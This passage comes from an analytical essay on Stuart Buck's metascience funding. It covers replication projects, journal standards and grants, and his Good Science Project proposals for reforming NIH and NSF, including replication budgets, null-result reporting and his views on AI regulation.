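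The deeper problem was that the original papers left out too much. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) described what happened to the 193 experiments they had selected from 53 papers, after some substitutions. None of the papers gave enough detail for another laboratory to design a repeat without asking the original authors. Those authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments, but were no help at all or did not answer for 32 percent. The team could not obtain the data it needed to calculate the original effect size for 68 percent of the experiments.

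The team had more problems once laboratory work began. In one case it had to produce tumour cells carrying a particular gene, at least 80 percent of them active, before it could put them into mice. It tried new cells, new genetic material and changes the original authors suggested, but never reached that level and gave up, leaving the original claim untested. On average, a replication took 197 weeks from the choice of a paper to publication. The team finished 50 of the 193 experiments.

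Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) reported in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that, where the original paper had claimed a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85 percent smaller. The effect was in the same direction in 79 percent of these cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The team also scored 112 effects on five yes-or-no tests and counted a replication as successful if it passed at least three. By this measure, 40 percent of positive effects and 80 percent of null results replicated, or 46 percent overall. In his history, Buck mistakenly gives 46 percent as the success rate for a separate group of experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. His readers would therefore suppose that positive findings, the ones a drug company would want to build on, replicated more often than they did.

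Buck argues that the obstacles were themselves a finding, so the project was not inefficient. This is largely right. The 193 experiments measure how poorly cancer biologists report their methods much more reliably than the 50 completed ones measure how often their results are true. The completed experiments were not a random sample, because they depended on the authors' help and on protocols that worked. In the commentary *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compared early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks out ideas for clinical trials. They thought it was selecting many findings that do not reproduce, but that researchers still needed to learn how it handles real effects.

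### The TOP Guidelines

Journals decide what authors must disclose, so Buck also tried to change their rules. During a break at an NSF workshop in February 2014, he and Marcia McNutt, then the editor of *Science*, began discussing common standards for journals, and Nosek joined them. Buck emailed the Arnolds a short request for $100,000, and they approved it in under 45 minutes. The money went to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, for workshops with editors and researchers from many fields.

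The result was the TOP Guidelines, eight standards with three levels each. For preregistration, a journal at the first level requires authors to state whether they preregistered the study. At the second, the journal can compare the paper with the plan during peer review. At the third, it publishes only preregistered work. A journal can begin at a low level on one standard and a high level on another, which made the guidelines easy to accept.

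It also made the guidelines easy to endorse. Buck says more than 5,000 journals and organisations have done so. But TOP Factor, a follow-up project he supported, compared journals' policies with the guidelines and found that many fall short. Buck calls this "performative reproducibility". The number of endorsers is therefore a poor measure of what the $100,000 achieved.

A smaller grant, of $82,859, produced more direct evidence about journal rules. Buck gave it to Malcolm Macleod, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh, to examine what happened when the *Nature* journals asked authors in the life sciences to report four basic features of their methods, such as whether they had assigned treatments at random. The share of articles that reported all four rose from zero to 16.4 percent, while in other journals it stayed near zero. So a rule can change what authors do, but most articles still fell short.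 In *A Venture Capitalist for Better Science*, a podcast interview with Issues in Science and Technology, Buck argued that reformers should study the costs and benefits of their own reforms, including data sharing.

### Other grants and the failures

The table lists some of Buck's other grants, with results as he described them in 2023.

| Grant | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METRICS, a Stanford centre for research on medical research | $4.9 million | Hundreds of papers and a number of newly trained researchers |
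| Ben Goldacre's work at Oxford on clinical trials | $1.24 million | Of 67 trials in leading journals, only nine reported their outcomes exactly as planned |
| Stanford Center for Reproducible Neuroscience | $3.6 million | An archive of brain scans from over 33,000 people, and a common data format |
| Good Pharma Scorecard, a ranking of drug companies | $4 million | Half of large companies improved data sharing within 30 days of a low score |
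| PubPeer, a site for anonymous criticism of papers | $562,800 | New software that cannot reveal users' identities |
| Retraction Watch's database | $280,926 | More than 41,000 retracted papers listed |
| Vivli, a platform for clinical trial data | $2.7 million | Data from over 6,600 trials, but less than one request per trial |

The METRICS grant shows how informally proposals reached Buck. Staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell heard the idea from Steven Goodman, a Stanford professor, and passed it on to him. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell gave this account soon afterwards in *Meta-Research Innovation Center at Stanford (METRICS)*, though Buck and Goodman both reviewed a draft. Buck is most confident about the difference he made at PubPeer. A scientist had gone to court to identify the site's anonymous commenters, and Buck introduced PubPeer to the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped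 to defend it. He thinks the site would probably have closed otherwise. Vivli troubled him more, because it does what he intended but hardly anyone uses the data. He suggested requiring doctoral students in data-heavy subjects to repeat a published analysis as part of their training.

Some grants failed. Buck awarded $545,630 for OpenTrials, which was meant to bring together everything known about each drug trial, from journal articles to regulators' files. The work depended on three independent groups with different ideas about the technology, and they never produced a useful database. Buck blames himself for trying to combine the groups.

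In 2016 he spent $58,368 on a competition for political scientists. Entrants registered a plan for analysing a national survey before that year's presidential election, and could win $2,000 if a leading journal published the study. They registered more than 50 plans, but only two papers came out of it. The organisers suspected that many entrants were young researchers who needed more guidance. One organiser added that the findings were hard to publish because they seemed unoriginal or showed no effect. The competition had been meant to get around the bias against publishing such findings.

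The most expensive disappointments were in nutrition. Buck advised the Arnolds on setting up the Nutrition Science Initiative, led by Peter Attia, a doctor, and Gary Taubes, a journalist. It aimed to rigorously test Taubes's long-held argument that carbohydrates, rather than calories, make people fat. In its pilot study, which Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2016, 17 overweight men switched from a high-carbohydrate diet to a very low-carbohydrate one with the same calories. They did not lose fat any faster. Hall saw this as evidence against the theory, but Taubes disputed the study's design. Attia left, the Arnolds' support ended, and in 2018 *Wired* reported that the $40 million effort had collapsed.

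Buck tried again with an $11 million trial comparing fat and carbohydrates, run by David Ludwig of Harvard and David Allison of Indiana University. The Covid pandemic arrived when a third of the participants had finished and another third were living at the research site. The researchers stopped the trial early. They had too few participants for a firm answer, and half of the data had quality problems.

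One reader of Buck's history complained that the foundation had backed leading scientists in psychology but journalists in nutrition, and compared the result to the fossil fuel industry's disinformation. The comparison goes too far, since the nutrition initiative paid for a study that embarrassed its co-founder. But the reader was right to question the choice of leader. A body set up to test a theory will have trouble persuading people if the theory's best-known advocate runs it. Buck had reason to foresee this problem, since he had warned in *Acting White* about researchers who confirm what they already believe.

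### Judgement against forecasts

Buck calls himself a venture capitalist for metascience. His rule was to find able people who were already doing good work in their spare time, give them money and leave them alone. He distrusts forecasts of impact because, he argues, if everyone can see that a project will do good, someone is probably already paying for it, much as a share price already reflects public news. A funder who wants to add something must therefore back work whose value is hard to show in advance. If Buck had been required to project impact, he would have had to give up many of his best grants or invent the numbers. He wants public funders to let programme officers award perhaps 20 percent of their money on judgement, with few conditions. He later pressed NIH and NSF to take more risks of this kind.

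In practice, Buck relied on more than intuition. Before he gave $4 million to the Good Pharma Scorecard, he asked Rob Califf, later the head of the Food and Drug Administration, about its founder. He also read about encryption in his spare time for a year before proposing a $1.8 million grant for software that analyses private data without revealing it.

A reader of the history objected that Buck could have justified his grants in advance, because he had chosen a field he expected to matter and teams he expected to do well, and so had reason to predict a high return. Buck called this a fair point, but said that when he requested the money for the psychology replications, he had not foreseen the paper in *Science* or its thousands of citations and would have predicted a much more ordinary impact. His answer shows that he could not tell which grant would succeed spectacularly, but he might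 still have been able to estimate the value of the whole group, as an investor does when backing twenty companies in the hope that one will succeed.

Another critic, who helps researchers apply for grants, replied in the Good Science Project newsletter that looking for people who do great things in their spare time favours those who have spare time. Researchers who care for children or sick relatives may have equally good ideas and never come to a funder's attention. She also observed that Buck relied on his own emails and documents as a funder, which don't mention people he never noticed. For the same reason, his history cannot show whether a funder's judgement picks better projects than a review panel would. A funder could test this by assigning applicants at random to one method or the other and comparing the results.

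## The Good Science Project and its proposals for US science funding

After leaving the Arnold Foundation, Buck launched the Good Science Project in April 2022 to change how the US government funds research. NIH and NSF together spend nearly $60 billion a year, roughly a thousand times the total he says he awarded at the foundation. Even a small change in how they fund research could therefore matter more than anything a private donor pays for.

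A $50,000 grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten helped launch the Good Science Project, which Buck planned as a think tank for "essays, blog posts, videos, and other public advocacy". Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, gave seed money, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nonprofit funded by tech billionaire wants to shake up science funding*. The Good Science Project also lists his brother John, Schmidt Futures, Emergent Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several individuals as funders. Brian Nosek, whose Center for Open Science Buck had funded, sits on the project's three-member board.

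The organisation works mainly through writing and meetings. By the end of its first year, according to an update from the Good Science Project (2022), its staff had met dozens of policymakers and stakeholders, and its mailing list had more than 1,400 subscribers, many of them in government. It had also published interviews with working scientists and held a workshop on NIH reform with two other think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Institute for Progress. The staff filed formal comments on the five-year plan of NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's peer review, but the final plan was almost identical to the draft.

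### Experiments on NIH's own methods

In *Investing in the Science of Science*, published in *Health Affairs*, Buck and Kadakia (2022) complained that NIH expects evidence from the scientists it funds but bases very few of its own core processes on evidence. They asked, for example, whether it is better to fund a person or a project, and how long a grant should last. Buck (2022) announced the article in a newsletter post of the same title, adding that nobody at the agency was responsible for trying out new answers. He reprinted the article in September 2026, when federal agencies were considering "metascience offices".

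The proposed remedy was a Center for NIH Innovation, modelled on a unit inside Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Affordable Care Act gave that unit $10 billion a decade, permission to set aside normal rules, and a procedure for making successful experiments permanent. Between 2010 and 2020 it launched 54 pilot schemes involving 26 million patients. One tested a tool for assessing heart disease risk in a randomised trial of nearly 400,000 patients.

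Buck also published draft legislation for the new centre, which would take over two existing NIH evaluation offices and collect ideas from other funders, researchers and the public. The centre could waive the legal requirement for peer review, for instance to let programme officers overrule reviewers, to fund a proposal that only one reviewer strongly supported, or to break ties by lottery. Where possible, it would assign methods at random or compare applicants who scored just above the funding line with those just below it. These two groups are nearly alike, so a later difference in their work is probably due to the grant. The draft left the budget blank, though the article asked for long-term protected funding.

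The proposal's main weakness is that scientific success takes decades to appear. Buck and Kadakia suggested measures that would be available sooner, such as the share of grants going to younger researchers or the failure rate of supposedly high-risk projects. The first doesn't measure whether the science is better. The second is ambiguous, because a high failure rate could reflect either bold or poor choices of project. In his draft, Buck sensibly asks the centre to study whether short-term results predict long-term ones, but it could take many years to learn which experiments had worked.

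The Medicare unit is also a mixed precedent. The Health Care Blog's *What the New York Times Got Wrong about Medicare's Innovation Center* (2014) defended it against a front-page article in which experts accused it of "squandering a crucial opportunity" by not using randomised trials. The unit later ran some, and Buck conceded that it had not revolutionised Medicare. A mandate to experiment evidently does not guarantee good experiments, and the words "where possible" in his draft would give NIH officials the same latitude. Medicare had to recruit or compel hospitals, but NIH has the advantage of running hundreds of review panels itself and could randomly assign them to different methods, as Buck later suggested.

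Buck gave too little argument for another clause in the draft, which follows the Medicare statute in barring courts from reviewing the centre's choice of what to test and on whom. In 2003 he had looked to federal judges to protect telephone companies from regulators who favoured influential groups. A scientist who loses a grant because of an experimental rule might want the same judicial protection.

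Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School made a similar case for experiments in *Experimentation at NIH* (2023), though he wrote it for a series the Good Science Project co-sponsored. The idea has precedents elsewhere in the federal government, where *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, a rebuilding.tech policy brief by Buck, counts well over 150 experiments by similar offices.

### Public money for replication

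In 2022 Buck proposed that NIH and NSF spend 0.1% of their budgets on replication. He made the full case in a *Harvard Data Science Review* article, which he reprinted in *New Article in Harvard Data Science Review* (2024). He wrote that even $50 million a year would be "transformative".

Buck was answering, among others, a senior NIH official who had told him privately that repeating an experiment exactly teaches scientists little. People who hold this view argue that no experiment is perfect and that what matters is whether a finding holds in different settings, so NIH should pay for new work that extends it. Buck replied that when an extension fails, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new setting made the difference. He described two laboratories on opposite coasts that got inconsistent results from the same breast cancer cells for about a year. The researchers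 finally visited each other and discovered that how fast they stirred the tissue changed the outcome. They learned this only because they were trying to match each other exactly.

Buck again cited the cancer biology project as evidence of poor reporting, but he overstated the problem when he wrote that it was possible to try to replicate a study "literally zero percent of the time". The team had completed 50 experiments, using details it got from the studies' authors.

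Jason Mitchell, a Harvard psychologist, had raised a different objection in 2014. He argued that a failed replication may show only that the replicators lack skill, just as a novice who follows a recipe exactly may still spoil the dish because cooks know things that recipes leave out. Buck answered that replicators are sometimes more skilled than the original team, and that drug companies, which badly want promising results to hold up, often can't reproduce them either. This is a good reply about whole fields, but it settles little about any single failure. Buck's example about stirring partly supports Mitchell, since capable scientists had trouble because of a detail nobody had known to write down.

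Mina Bissell, one of the scientists behind the discovery about stirring, had objected to outside checks. In *Replication backlash*, Gelman (2013) quotes her concern about replication by "an independent, self-appointed entity that will charge for the service". The two laboratories in her case wanted to agree and were willing to travel. Like the cancer biology team, a public programme would often deal with authors who have no such wish. But NIH has leverage that the Arnold Foundation lacked, because it could make cooperation a condition of its grants.

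Some researchers doubt that failed replications are a sign of trouble. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) cites an argument that science may need a lot of non-replicable work to progress well, possibly close to the present amount. Even if that is right, scientists would still benefit from knowing which results not to build on.

Jordan Dworkin, a friend of Buck's, addressed the question of cost by building a model to estimate when a replication does more good than a new study. The model uses citations to measure how much attention a failed replication could redirect. The average paper gets about 2.5 percent of its citations in its first year, 7.5 percent in its second and 12 percent in each of the next three. Almost half its direct influence is over by the sixth year, so a late replication can correct less. The model also assumes that a failed replication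 reduces later citations by only about 35 percent.

In *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, a January 2026 exchange with Dworkin, Buck objected that a paper's influence can outlast its citations. A 2006 Alzheimer's paper that was probably fraudulent has more than 3,600 citations, 414 of them since 2021, and many later studies may have relied on its idea without citing it. Dworkin ran a similar case through his model, assuming a 33 percent chance that the finding would fail. A replication returned 59 times its cost in year three, 39 times in year five, and still nine times in year ten. These figures assume a citation total that nobody could have known so early, but they show how much delay reduces the return.

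Dworkin added that once hundreds of studies rest on a finding, one failed replication is unlikely to dislodge it. One of Buck's examples supports this. In 2021 researchers repeated "The Illusion of Control", a famous 1975 psychology study, with more than 10,800 participants and did not reproduce the original result. Their paper received 42 citations in four years, while the original still gets about 200 a year.

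Buck agreed that early replication is better and that repeating the follow-up studies may be more useful than repeating the original. He maintained that NIH could make scientists take notice of replications by showing the results beside the original paper on PubMed, its index of medical research, and by marking down grant applicants who cite a study but ignore its failed replication. If Dworkin is right, a fund that simply repeated famous old papers would waste much of its money. It should look for recent papers whose influence is still growing, but that requires forecasting impact, which Buck had distrusted as a grantmaker.

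### Reporting null results

A replication fund can test only published results. In September 2026, Buck, Josh New and Aishwarya Khanduja published "Mandatory Reporting of Null Results" in the Good Science Project newsletter. Evidence that null results go unreported comes from 249 studies conducted under an NSF-sponsored programme of social science experiments. According to Neil Malhotra of Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers never wrote up about 65 percent of the studies that had null findings. Other scientists may then repeat the same failed idea, or get a positive result by chance and publish it with nothing in the literature to contradict it.

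Buck had proposed a specific rule two years earlier, in the Good Science Project's *Metascience Reforms at NIH* (2024). The lead researcher on every NIH grant would have to write at least five pages a year about failures or null results and post them on a public server. NIH would pilot the rule and could randomly audit researchers who had never reported a null result. He did not estimate the cost. The rule would bypass journals, whose lack of interest in null findings had helped cause his 2016 competition for political scientists to fail.

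A joint project of the Good Science Project and the Federation of American Scientists produced a related plan, *Improving Research Transparency and Efficiency through Mandatory Publication of Study Results* (Ellis, 2025). It proposed that every federal grant lead either to a paper in a journal that accepts null results or to a public account of the hypothesis, methods and results. Grant holders could withhold trade secrets. Ellis argued that research with no hypothesis to disprove still produces something to share.

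Federal rules have required researchers to report clinical trial results since 2007, but enforcement has been weak. Government inspectors found that NIH had failed to ensure timely reporting in roughly half of the trials it funded in 2019 and 2020, according to The Scientist's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results*. NIH also let some researchers who had broken the rules start new trials. Omissions are easier to detect in clinical trials, because organisers must list trials in a public database. No such list exists for ordinary laboratory experiments, so an official reading five pages of failures could not tell what the scientist had left out.

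Buck proposed audits to deal with evasion, but he justified them badly. He wrote that anyone with no null results to report "may well be engaged in academic fraud". A more innocent explanation, which Buck gives in his own account of publication bias, is that scientists have little reason to write such results up. The rule would also add to the paperwork that the Good Science Project campaigns to reduce. Federally funded researchers already spend 44 percent of their research time on bureaucracy, according to a survey cited by a Senate committee. A pilot could show whether other scientists use the reports enough to justify the time spent on them.

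### His influence on Congress and NIH

In March 2024, Congress passed an NIH budget with eight instructions on metascience. In one, Congress urged the agency to create or empower a team to experiment with peer review and funding methods. In another, it provided $10 million for replication and fraud detection.

Buck probably contributed to the first. By his account, he proposed the NIH centre at a Stanford meeting in July 2022, then met congressional staff who liked the idea and introduced them to a former deputy director of the Medicare unit. The Senate committee wrote its instruction the following year. This sequence is persuasive evidence of his influence, although it rests on his word. However, the committee adopted a much weaker version of his proposal, with no new legal powers or money.

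The evidence on replication is more circumstantial. The House suggested $50 million, which was about a thousandth of NIH's budget, the share Buck had recommended, though the Senate's lower figure prevailed. But other people had been worrying about unreliable research for years. Times Higher Education's *Congress pushes NIH to review reproducibility and ‘near misses’* (2024) quotes Buck in support of the measure without crediting him with it, and notes that NIH had long acknowledged the need to improve in the areas on Congress's list.

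The clearest sign of Buck's influence is in a white paper on NIH that Senator Bill Cassidy's office released in May 2024. Many universities expect scientists to pay their own salaries out of grants, and the paper quotes an unnamed respondent who called this a "rarely discussed but glaring conflict of interest". Buck said the wording came from the Good Science Project. The paper recommended only further study of the issue.

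Instructions in a budget document also do not guarantee that an agency will change. Buck asked why NIH would obey them when it had ignored a 2006 law requiring an advisory board to review its structure. The board had been inactive since 2015. Buck had pressed for its revival since 2022, as had members of Congress, whose letter he publicised in *Welcome to the Good Science Project Substack*. The 2024 budget ordered NIH to reconvene the board, and NIH did. Progress on other orders was slower. According to the Good Science Project's *Update on Metascience-Related Language in the NIH Budget*, the budget text released in January 2026 shows that the Senate was still waiting to review plans for more flexible grants, though it had wanted the plans within a year.

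The same text was a setback for replication. The House had proposed $100 million, but the final version dropped the sum and only encouraged NIH to establish a programme. Buck noted that agencies routinely treat such language as optional, but he expected NIH to act anyway because its director, Jay Bhattacharya, strongly favours replication. Bhattacharya later told the Senate that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposed $100 million for a new replication and reproducibility initiative, twice the annual sum Buck had called transformative. Because Bhattacharya already supported replication, the proposal is a success for the cause more than evidence of Buck's influence.

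In June 2026 the Good Science Project's *Metascience in the House Budget* welcomed the House committee's interest in issues "coming from places like the Good Science Project and others". The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027, released in November, also includes metascience language. Neither committee's text is final, and the $100 million that disappeared in January is a reason to wait for the agreed version.

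### The Trump administration's changes to science agencies

Buck has welcomed Bhattacharya's support for replication but criticised much else that the Trump administration has done to science. His main target has been the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. He had wanted DOGE to reduce paperwork for NIH-funded scientists, but wrote in January 2026 that it had instead raised inefficiency to "literally unheard-of levels". In *Metascience and House Appropriations* (2025), he said DOGE had tried to "basically kill off" the federal institute for workplace safety research. He was pleased that the House recommended $239.5 million more for the institute than the $73 million the administration had requested.

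He also sided with the Senate against a ban on sending grant money to research partners abroad, because some clinical trials cannot recruit enough patients in a single country.

Buck has been more open to changing indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers a university's buildings and administration. The first Trump administration wanted to limit them to 10 percent. Buck wrote in 2024 that a low cap would be hard to impose on universities that had expanded expecting higher payments. He suggested that universities accept a cap in exchange for the government removing many of the regulations that raise their costs. The January 2026 budget text instead barred agencies from changing the existing system.

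### Artificial intelligence

Buck has written only occasionally about AI in research. In 2024 he called the use of algorithms to detect problems in published studies "a promising avenue to explore further". In June 2026 his organisation's newsletter urged NIH to be much more proactive in giving AI models access to a secure data platform. In August the newsletter carried an article on AI peer review from another publication, *In One Lifetime*, which does not state his views.

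His longest piece on the subject, the Good Science Project's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* (2024), is mostly about law. Buck argued that official definitions of AI are broad enough to include a word processor's autocorrect, and that governments should regulate harmful uses such as fraud, regardless of the tool. He acknowledged that a California bill and the European Union's AI Act were more precise, since they singled out models trained with more than a set amount of computation (10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations, respectively). But he considered those thresholds arbitrary and pointed out that a dangerous system might need far less computation. He also wrote that most medical AI tools were of low quality or clinically useless, and that the Food and Drug Administration was the right body to check them.

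The argument works well for fraud, which the law can punish afterwards, but less well for his other main example, biological weapons. Buck praised the federal list of dangerous germs and toxins as regulation "targeted at the right level", but that list restricts who may possess them, before anyone has done harm. He did not think language models needed similar precautions, because written instructions for making a virus were already available and would-be terrorists lacked the training and laboratories to use them. His case against special rules therefore depends on how much practical help a model can give, which may change as models improve.
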